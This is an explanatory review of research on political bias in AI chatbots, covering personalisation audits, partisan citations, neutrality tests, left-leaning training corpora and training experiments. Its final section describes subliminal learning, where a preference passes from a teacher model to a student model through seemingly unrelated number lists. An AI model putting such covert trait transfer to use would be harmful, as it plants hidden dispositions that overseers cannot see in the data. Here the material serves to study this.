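Few people state their party before asking about tariffs, but a chatbot with a memory may have picked it up from earlier conversations. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) examined this in the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP, 2026) gives their preliminary results.

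They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that used their account to ask ChatGPT political questions, such as where the candidates stood on corruption or whom to vote for. The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the difference between the two memory-off answers showed how much variation to expect by chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

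Memory made a small but detectable difference. An answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, which is about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, and the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

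These effects are much smaller than Törnberg and Schimmel's, as expected, because a memory of past conversations is a weaker hint than a declaration of party loyalty, and most of the questions were requests for information rather than opinions. The real effect could be somewhat larger, since switching memory off may leave some personalisation in place. A model can often still access the user's name and approximate location.

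An audit that averaged over all users could miss this kind of slant, since a shift to the left for Democrats and a shift to the right for Republicans would cancel out. The field audit avoids that problem, but people who let researchers send questions through their accounts may not be typical, and the two AI judges may share leanings that their ratings would not reveal. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that an MIT team with a similar project was more cautious and thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

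### Makers, languages and versions

Left and right are awkward categories for comparing an American model with a Chinese one. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, instead had models describe political figures and analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. The judgements differed between models from different parts of the world, and between Chinese models focused on the domestic market and those focused on international users. A model's judgements also changed with the language of the prompt.

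Dolan (2026) covered the version published in a journal this year, writing in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that models tend to adopt the perspectives of the companies and countries that build them. The evidence is weaker than "adopt" suggests. Companies in different countries use different mixtures of languages, hire different raters and obey different laws, and any of these could produce the pattern without anyone at the company intending it. The simple version of the claim also makes differences between languages particularly hard to explain, because a model has the same maker in every language. One possible cause of those differences is state media in the training data.

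A company can also change a model after an audit. Brookings researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics shifted in Washington. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, described how models' associations between candidates and personal traits shifted over time. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded exact version numbers and dates because a label such as "GPT Chat Latest" refers to whichever model is current.

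### What a web search brings in

Chatbots can also pick up slant from web searches. In an audit published in September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, asked seven chatbots about elections and checked whether they cited partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

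Each chatbot gave 24 answers. ChatGPT cited these sites in 17 of them (70.8%), Claude in 12 (50%), Gemini in 10 (41.7%) and Grok in seven (29.2%), so the gap between Claude and Gemini is only two answers.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This gap may not reflect a left-wing bias in the models, because NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. A chatbot that cited whatever it found would cite them more often. The 48.2% applies to prompts involving 12 particular sites, not to election questions in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest here, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

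NPR found much the same thing a month later. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited a network of imitation news sites in 19 answers about competitive House races, or about half of those NPR tested. When asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, it listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories are all about McCann.

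A chatbot with no political leaning could have given that answer, and a questionnaire would not have predicted it. Searching doesn't have to go wrong this way, though. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. Chatbots also did better than expected in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which asked them 30 questions based on false claims from China, Iran and Russia.

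### What governments and companies count as neutral

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's choice of diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma is not neutral.

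This definition concerns what developers intend, whereas every audit described so far measures what models write. A model that absorbed a lean from web text, without anyone intending it, could comply with the order. In December 2025, guidance from the White House budget office told agencies to ask suppliers for documents, such as usage policies and descriptions of the model, and for a way to report bad answers. It did not set a test with a passing score. Outsiders can't observe intent, and they may never see the documents suppliers give agencies. Schaul notes that the order made Democrats fear a tilt to the right, and Brookings warned that such pressure to please officials would undermine trust in chatbots.

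OpenAI published its own test of political bias in October 2025. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults: expressing personal political opinions, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% better than its earlier models, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. The second figure is low partly because it counts all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. OpenAI explained its method and gave examples but didn't release the full set of questions, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

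OpenAI found the most bias in answers to emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, objected that it had received biased answers to entirely neutral questions. One asked ChatGPT to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for a government shutdown. The wording is calm, but the one-word limit, a more extreme version of the Post's 30-word limit, allows no balanced answer except a refusal.

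In Anthropic's November 2025 test, a model is neutral if it treats opposing requests alike. The test contains 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as a request to explain why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better and the same request about the Republican approach. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 passed on 95% of the pairs, slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%), and ahead of GPT-5 (89%). Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test with a different judge, which seems wise because Anthropic made both the judge and one of the models tested.

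A model can score high on Anthropic's test and still show a clear lean on the Post's. The Swedish study shows how this can happen. Its models almost always argued for or against a proposal when told to, whatever they wrote by default. Claude could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty, yet give only the case against it when someone just asks whether to keep it.

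## What is in the training data, and how closely answers follow it

Researchers have to measure both a chatbot's training text and its answers to learn whether its lean comes from that text. A corpus of billions of documents is too large to read, so researchers have a language model label a random sample and compare some of the labels with human ones. Most results so far show that English web text and models both lean left, but the link between the two is harder to establish than the published correlations suggest.

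### Labelling a corpus nobody can read

The broadest study of political content in training data is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026). They examined six datasets. Four cover successive training stages of the model Olmo 3. The other two are RefinedWeb, which was used to train Falcon 2, and the Pile, which was used to train Pythia.

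They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection even when the file is too large to load at once. If the sample size is 200,000, the program keeps the first 200,000 documents, then adds document number $k$ with probability $200{,}000/k$, replacing a random document already in the sample. With a sample this large, the sampling error on a share of 3% is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

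A language model then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where "neutral" covers both centrist and non-political documents. The researchers tested the model on 4,434 articles from 94 American news outlets. Two people with postgraduate degrees in relevant subjects had already labelled each article, and a third had settled their disagreements.

In all six datasets, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, by ratios from 1.66:1 to 6.28:1. Most documents leaned neither way. When the researchers sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest groups included casual conversation, Python code and arithmetic, and only 658 documents were in the group on government and elections. A small share can still be many documents, since 1% of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would be 97 million.

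The post-training data contained less political text, but that text was more skewed to the left. In the main pretraining corpus of the older OLMo 2, for example, 4.2% of documents leaned left and 1.5% leaned right. In the example answers used for its post-training, 1.5% leaned left and 0.12% leaned right, a ratio of about 12 to one.

### How many are false alarms?

The paper's weak point is how it labels articles. In the first version, the classifier matched the human labels on 75% of the news articles. It seldom confused left with right, but it labeled 14.1% of the neutral articles left-leaning and 5.5% right-leaning. Such errors matter a great deal when nearly everything in a corpus is neutral. Given 100,000 neutral articles, this classifier would label 14,100 as left-leaning and 5,500 as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.6 to one. It produced similar ratios on the actual corpora, 2.3 in RefinedWeb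 and 2.6 in the Pile.

That may be a coincidence, because many of the classifier's political labels could be false alarms, and its false alarms lean left. The test on news articles can't rule this out, although Python code is easier to recognise as neutral than a news story, and the classifier gave a political label to only about 4% of RefinedWeb and 5% of the Pile.

For the revision, Ceron and colleagues switched to two newer models and counted a document as political if either classified it that way. This finds more political documents but also mislabels more nonpolitical ones. The revised paper also reports counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile identical to those in the first version, which would be odd if the new models had produced them.

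They also checked this without a classifier, by counting documents from news outlets whose lean they already knew. In the revised paper, left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of these documents in three of the corpora. But the list had 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so left-leaning outlets would supply 79% even if every outlet contributed equally. The first version of the paper corrected for this, which lowered the share to between 59% and 65%, a milder left lean of between 1.5 and 1.9 to one.

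All these figures count documents, but a model learns from tokens. A long magazine essay therefore contributes far more to training than a two-line blog post, although each counts once here.

### Scoring support and opposition

A general lean doesn't say which policies a corpus favours. For that, the researchers had a language model decide whether each political document supported, opposed or took no position on each of eight policy issues. The stance score for an issue is

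$$S_{pol} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ is the number of supporting documents and $O$ the number of opposing ones. With 300 supporting and 100 opposing, the score is 200/400, or 0.5. It runs from −1 (all oppose) to 1 (all support). Documents without a position don't affect it, so a corpus with three supporters, one opponent and a million indifferent pages would also score 0.5.

The counts for RefinedWeb give these scores:

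| Policy issue | Support | Oppose | Stance score | Left-wing position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | Support |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | Support |
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | Support |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | Support |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | Oppose |
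| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | Oppose |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | Oppose |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | Oppose |

All eight scores lean left, but by very different amounts. Text about migration is nearly evenly split, while text about the environment supports more protection by almost four to one.

To check this step, a master's student and one of the paper's authors labelled 200 documents. Qwen3.6, one of the two models tested, had an average precision of 77%, which is roughly the share of its labels that matched the human ones. Precision was lowest on law and order, at 69%. The task is hard for people as well, since two students labelling for the first version agreed well about migration but rather poorly about economic policy.

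Changing the classifier can change whether training data appears to support or oppose a policy. The pretraining data was classified as opposing an open foreign policy in the first version and as favouring one in the revision. Few of the documents covered the same subjects as the foreign policy statements put to the models. Those statements were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were about subjects such as the war in Ukraine and detention at Guantánamo.

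### What a correlation of 0.88 shows

To score the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries, such as one calling for free childcare at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in six wordings, with 12 different instructions, and collected 30 answers to every combination. That makes 2,160 answers per statement. A model's score on a statement, $r$, is its agreements minus its disagreements, divided by their sum. They then combined the scores for model $m$ on policy $p$ as

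$$\text{Stance}(p,m) = \frac{\sum_j |r_{m,j}|\, a_{p,j}\, r_{m,j}}{\sum_j |r_{m,j}|}$$

where $a$ is 1 if agreeing with statement $j$ supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. The weighting reduces the influence of statements on which the model keeps changing its answer. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on one statement in favour of a policy and −0.2 on another. The formula gives (0.64 − 0.04)/1, or 0.6, where a plain average would give 0.3. So the weighting can also make a model seem more decided than it is.

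The correlation between each model's eight policy scores and the eight scores for its training data averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

The correlation of 0.88 is based on only eight issues, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, about 0.46 to 0.98 by the usual formula. The more serious problem is that the left-wing position is support on four issues and opposition on the other four, as the last column of the table shows. Any two sources that lean left will tend to score high on the first four and low on the rest, so they will correlate strongly whether or not either learned from the other.

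Suppose a model took the left-wing side of every issue with equal force, scoring 1 on the first four rows and −1 on the last four. Its scores would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb scores, even if it had never seen RefinedWeb. A correlation of 0.88 therefore shows that models and their data lean the same way, but shows little about whether models pick up the finer pattern, such as the web's near-balance on migration. A better test would recode every issue so that left is positive, then check whether models lean most strongly on the same issues as their data.

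The corpora's stance scores also correlate with one another at 0.93 to 0.997, so a model that matches its own corpus will match its competitors' corpora too. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that correlation doesn't establish causation.

In the first version of the paper, the base models already leaned the same way on most issues, though no rater had influenced them. This suggests that at least some of the lean comes from pretraining. The base models' answers were weak and inconsistent, however, and Pythia slightly favoured restricting migration. OLMo 2's answers became much firmer after post-training, mostly in the same direction. That doesn't show how much post-training adds to the lean, because firmer answers could mean either that the lean is stronger or just that the model has learned to answer questions. Only the OLMo models come with data for every stage, so the comparison relies on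 one model family.

### Thirty-two court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) had more data points to correlate in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, for which a survey had recorded Americans' opinions of each ruling. They asked eight models the survey questions, 30 times per case.

They then searched five corpora for documents containing the names of each case's parties or keywords about the case. The search found between 57 and 2,005 documents per case in Dolma, the corpus of an earlier OLMo model. Llama 3 rated how far each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a human's.

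Two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, so Dolma's scores account for between a third and two-fifths of the variation in OLMo's answers across the cases. This fit is looser than 0.88 implies, but probably more informative, because the cases cover narrower questions and the survey provides another point of comparison. OLMo's answers matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans.

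The result is less clear for other models. The larger Llama 3 model correlated at 0.53 with a corpus similar to its training data and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be chance. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI keeps secret, correlated with all three corpora (Dolma and two others), regardless of which they were trained on. Xu and colleagues found no significant link to post-training data, but this means little because one post-training dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the other for only 10.

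Both studies also used language models to judge the text. The court study used Llama 3 both to judge the corpora and as one of the models compared with them. If the judge was trained on the same web pages, its judgments of what counts as neutral may reflect those pages.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reports an analysis of *C4*, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, in which language models played various personas and labelled text on 15 sensitive topics. C4 leaned strongly left on social topics such as abortion and gay rights but was fairly balanced on economic ones. In RefinedWeb, by contrast, text on free markets leaned left almost as strongly as text on minority rights. Both corpora come largely from Common Crawl, so the difference may lie in which economic questions the researchers chose and how they labelled the answers.

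### Why the text might lean left

The simplest explanation is that left-leaning people and organisations publish more English text on the open web. The list of 94 outlets offers some support, since these are the most visited American news sites and 74 of them lean left. In OLMo 2's data, the largest sources of left-leaning text were The Guardian and HuffPost. Right-leaning text came more from blogs and online communities such as FreeRepublic, with a smaller contribution from traditional conservative publications such as National Review.

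Filtering seems to add to the lean a little. OLMo 2's second pretraining stage used a more strictly filtered dataset, in which the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was 3.1, compared with 2.8 in the main corpus. The mix of sources changed more. Prominent news outlets accounted for 7% of right-leaning documents in the main corpus and 1% in the filtered one, while their share of left-leaning documents rose from 11% to 14%. The conservative sources that remained included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. A model trained on this mixture might describe conservative views often enough but badly, because the data contains so few of their better advocates.

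However, datasets with different filters had almost the same stance scores, which suggests that the filters aren't the main cause. It's also possible that the filters all tend to keep the same kinds of text. Finding out which explanation is right would require comparing each corpus with the raw pages its developers discarded.

Some of the skew may also come from what counts as left-wing. An accurate article about the damage done by air pollution may read as support for environmental protection. The labels record a document's position but not whether its claims are true, so they can't show whether the skew comes from opinions or from facts that favor one side. A view labeled left-wing can also be popular. In the survey behind the court study, 83% of Americans, including 75% of Republicans, agreed with the ruling that employers can't fire people for being gay. A corpus in which most documents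 agreed with the ruling would get a high score for "liberal society" while closely matching public opinion.

### Which sites stay out

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that among 3,668 news outlets, 58.0% of politically neutral ones blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. By itself, this blocking would leave a corpus with less news from neutral outlets and a larger share from right-leaning ones, so it can't explain the left lean in models' answers.

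The blocking is recent. In September 2022, only about 3% of the sites studied blocked Common Crawl's crawler, and sites with balanced audiences were no more likely to block it than partisan ones. Common Crawl's news archive began to shrink around mid-2023, according to *Infini-News* (2026), which notes the coincidence in timing but does not claim a cause. The archive never included paywalled articles.

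Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, and found that hyperpartisan sites' share of the text had grown. The size of the increase is unclear because the paper gives conflicting figures, from 12% to 55% in relative terms. One set of figures puts hyperpartisan right-wing content at 24.8% in 2025 and hyperpartisan left-wing content at 22.4%. If those figures are right, the left lean that other researchers found must come mainly from newspapers and websites that aren't hyperpartisan.

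Partisan text also affects what a model learns about words that aren't partisan. "Immigrant" appeared unusually often in the same sentence as "detention" in the hyperpartisan left-wing pages, and as "illegal" in the right-wing ones.

### Whose writing the filters remove

Filters select by social group as well as by politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite Dodge and colleagues' 2021 documentation of C4 as showing that filters against "undesirable" content disproportionately exclude text from and about minorities. A rule that drops pages containing sexual terms or slurs may remove pornography and abuse, but also a support forum for gay teenagers or an essay about being the target of a slur. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues found from the high-school newspapers that filtering favored writing from wealthier, more urban areas.

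Newer filters often select text for educational value instead of screening out bad words. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model scored half a million snippets of text for educational quality, and a small program trained on those scores then rated hundreds of millions more. This may work better than a list of forbidden words, which anyone can read, but it is harder to inspect because it relies on one model's ratings of what is educational.

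The largest exclusion is by language. About half (50.5%) of the million most visited websites are mainly in English, with Japanese at 6.2% and Spanish at 6.0%. That count is based on users of Google's Chrome browser, so it misses much of the Chinese web. A 2025 sample of Common Crawl had a similar mix, with somewhat more German. FineWeb and Olmo 3's web data include only English pages, and pages in other languages are removed before anyone judges their quality or politics.

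The language of the training text can also affect a model's viewpoint. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, was one of the two models in the court study that didn't follow the pattern, and Xu and colleagues suggest that its non-English training text contained a different distribution of political views. In some languages, state media may supply much of the training text.

English corpora include writing from outside the United States, since people in places such as Lagos and Delhi also publish in English. Narendra Modi and his party, the BJP, were among the main topics of political documents in both the Pile and RefinedWeb. But Ceron and colleagues tested their left–right classifier only on American news, so its accuracy on articles about the BJP is unknown.

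## What happens when researchers change the training data

Language models and their training data lean the same way, but that alone doesn't show that the data caused the lean. To test whether it did, researchers train copies of one model on different text and ask every copy the same questions. If only the text differed, consistent differences between the answers must come from the text.

Training each copy of a model from scratch would come closest to what AI companies do, but it is very expensive. Two cheaper methods, continued pretraining and fine-tuning, start from an existing model. In continued pretraining, a base model keeps learning to predict the next word, using newly chosen text. This resembles the last part of Olmo 3's pretraining, which took about 10% of the computation according to Ceron and colleagues. Fine-tuning trains a model on example answers or rated pairs of answers,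 as companies do in post-training. Both methods measure how far new text can move a model that already has a viewpoint, which isn't quite the same as explaining where that viewpoint came from.

### Partisan news and Reddit

In an influential early experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*) collected left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news outlets and from Reddit. This gave them six corpora of similar size, with hateful posts filtered out. They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus, then gave the models the Political Compass Test, which is scored from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right).

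The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from training on left-wing Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, compared with 0.64 for news, but news had the larger effect on its economic score (0.90 against 0.61). The researchers suspect this is because news outlets often report on the economy, while political arguments on social media are more often about social issues. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the scores to the extremes.

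The researchers then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy differed by less than three percentage points, but the mistakes affected different groups. The left-wing Reddit version scored 89.8 out of 100 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people. The right-wing Reddit version scored 88.0 and 86.9. Models trained on left-leaning text were also more likely to flag misinformation from right-leaning outlets and less likely to flag it from outlets such as CNN. Models trained on right-leaning text did the reverse. Viewpoints in training data can therefore affect how a model classifies text, even when its output contains no opinions.

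The partisan versions combined were 90.9% accurate on misinformation, compared with 88.6% for the best single version. Feng and colleagues credit the range of perspectives. That may be right, but combining models usually improves accuracy even when the models don't differ politically.

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards. RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so the researchers measured its views by having it fill in the blank in "I ___ with this statement". The next section describes an experiment that added Chinese state media to the training of Llama 2, a much more capable model.

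### Training in English, answering in Italian

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested whether a viewpoint learned in one language spreads to others. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1, on statements from English-language party manifestos. Each training set contained 20,000 examples, made from 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements. Each example paired a statement with two replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing, and marked one as better. In the left-wing set, the better reply agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones. The right-wing set reversed this. Agreement was the better reply half the time, so a model couldn't do well by agreeing with everything.

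The researchers tested the models on the same 239 voting-guide statements that Ceron and colleagues used, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Although the training was entirely in English, their opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. After training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama 3.1 showed one, on the welfare state. Right-wing training had the larger effect, probably because both models started on the left and had further to move.

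The effect was weaker in free writing. When the researchers asked for opinionated summaries of political topics, nearly all the models still leaned left, including those with right-wing training, which leaned left the least. Training a model to pick particular options may change its multiple-choice answers more than its free writing.

These results suggest that a lean in English web text could reach someone who chats with a model only in Italian. They don't show that models express the same opinions in every language. Buyl and colleagues found differences between languages, and Weeber and colleagues note that Chinese or Arabic might give different results from the five Western languages they tested.

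### What example answers teach

The manifesto data was partisan by design, while *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined how ordinary post-training data affects a model's views. The researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on two popular sets of example answers, which are normally used to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers written by a program.

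The researchers then asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, five times each, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Its labels matched human judgement on 92% of a sample of 100.

Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the model got close to that level in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way, with 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive. The two assistants therefore answered differently on immigration because of their training data, even though they shared a base model and nobody had chosen the data for its views on immigration.

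A popular explanation for chatbots' left lean is that the people who write and rate answers are left-wing. Weeber and colleagues trace this explanation to a 2023 paper by Santurkar and colleagues, who found a stronger lean after post-training and suspected that the crowd workers were mostly young, educated and liberal. Bhatia and colleagues found that ratings affected models' values less than example answers did. They reported "minimal to no value drift" after training the models further on two standard sets of rated pairs. The better and worse answers in these pairs usually differed in length or tone, not in viewpoint.

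Some of their results were larger than "minimal" suggests. With SimPO, one of the three training methods they tried, ratings raised support on immigration by 0.18, slightly more than Alpaca had, and support on climate change by 0.27.

They also built a set of 9,453 questions, each with one supportive and one opposed answer, to test what happens when the rated answers disagree. Marking the supportive answers as better raised support on immigration by 0.53 with direct preference optimisation, the method Weeber and colleagues used. The rise was 0.15 with SimPO and zero with PPO, an older method that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. Raters' politics can therefore change a model's views a great deal, but only if the raters see answers that disagree and the training method allows the model to change.

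### How post-training narrows the range of answers

Post-training can also make a model's answers more alike without favouring a side. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) measured this in 13 versions of Olmo 3. They collected 16 answers to each question, across 15 kinds of task, and calculated how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. "Think" reasons before answering, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" is trained without the example answers and rated pairs.

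| Version | Example answers | Rated pairs | Rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The loss was greater on contested questions about values, where Think lost 78% of its diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the 2.3 million example answers Think was trained on, which came from only two other models. Instruct learned from a wider mix of sources and lost less at that stage. The two models aren't directly comparable, though, because Instruct's training started from the Think model after its first stage rather than from the base model.

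A 78% loss of diversity doesn't mean that 78% of the viewpoints disappeared. Think's answers to the value questions still contradicted each other fairly often, although the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected several real positions or incoherence. The measure also ignores variety within a single answer. Some of the narrowing is improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the lost diversity was among correct answers.

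Raters may contribute to the narrowing by preferring familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the raters found the more predictable answer more helpful. They modelled the rating of answer $y$ to question $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

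where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a base model gives it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If familiarity didn't matter, $\alpha$ would be zero. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so part of this may be a reasonable preference for good writing.

Training on such ratings changes the probabilities. Among equally useful answers, the best-scoring model has

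$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Take the base model from the first section, which called a policy "good" 75% of the time and "bad" 25%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2 and the split becomes 90/10, exactly as if someone had lowered the temperature to 0.5. If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, the split becomes 96/4. The minority view nearly vanishes even though no rater had any opinion about the policy.

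Replacing the human raters with models probably wouldn't help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges also prefer text they find easy to predict, and reports that post-training barely changes this preference.

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities, which requires no retraining. In creative writing, this recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet kept choosing states such as California and Texas, but when asked for a list with probabilities, it came close to the proportions in a corpus of web text. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the answering stage can't restore diversity, but the change they tried was switching off the model's reasoning. At least some of the missing answers seem to survive post-training and to be available to users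 who prompt for them in the way Zhang and colleagues suggest.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

If training can create a slant, it should also be able to reduce one. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, using about 1,000 prompts to train Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. For half of the prompts, a judge model compared each answer with a left-wing and a right-wing answer written in advance, and rewarded it most when it fell midway between them. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but evasive answer earned little. For the other half, they rewarded direct, substantial help.

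The test used 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers asked models to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong. A different judge model scored how evenly each model treated the two subjects in tone and framing, and how helpful its answers were.

| Model | Even treatment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
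| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

As the last two rows show, the simpler approach of using Anthropic's published instructions made Claude more balanced but less helpful by about the same amount. Training improved both scores and raised Qwen's result on Anthropic's paired-request test from 82% to 98%.

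Some of this success depends on definitions. Phan and colleagues call their second score "Helpfulness Consistency", but it averages helpfulness, so a model that refused both sides equally would score badly. A high score means that the model will write a one-sided case for almost anything on request, which some people would consider a drawback. The pairs are also debatable, since they match empathy with logic and systemic racism with rugged individualism, and a fair writer could easily treat the two sides of these pairs differently. The midpoint depends on the two prewritten answers, so if one is milder, the model learns a lopsided idea of balance. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also acknowledge that their subjects are American and Western and that their tests are only one message long.

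The training also had effects beyond its target. In hypothetical choices that forced it to trade off lives, the original Qwen typically weighted white people's lives about 38 times as heavily as those of other racial groups. After the training, the typical ratio was about three.

### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

Training can even transmit a preference through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. The student is never given the instruction about owls, but it often names owls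 when asked for its favourite animal.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues considered a shared base model necessary for transfer through number lists, but later experiments found weak transfer between different base models.

The effect also depends on how the student model is trained. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" sets its size. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16 million numbers in a 4,000 by 4,000 grid inside the model, while a rank-1 add-on has only 8,000. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaked at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

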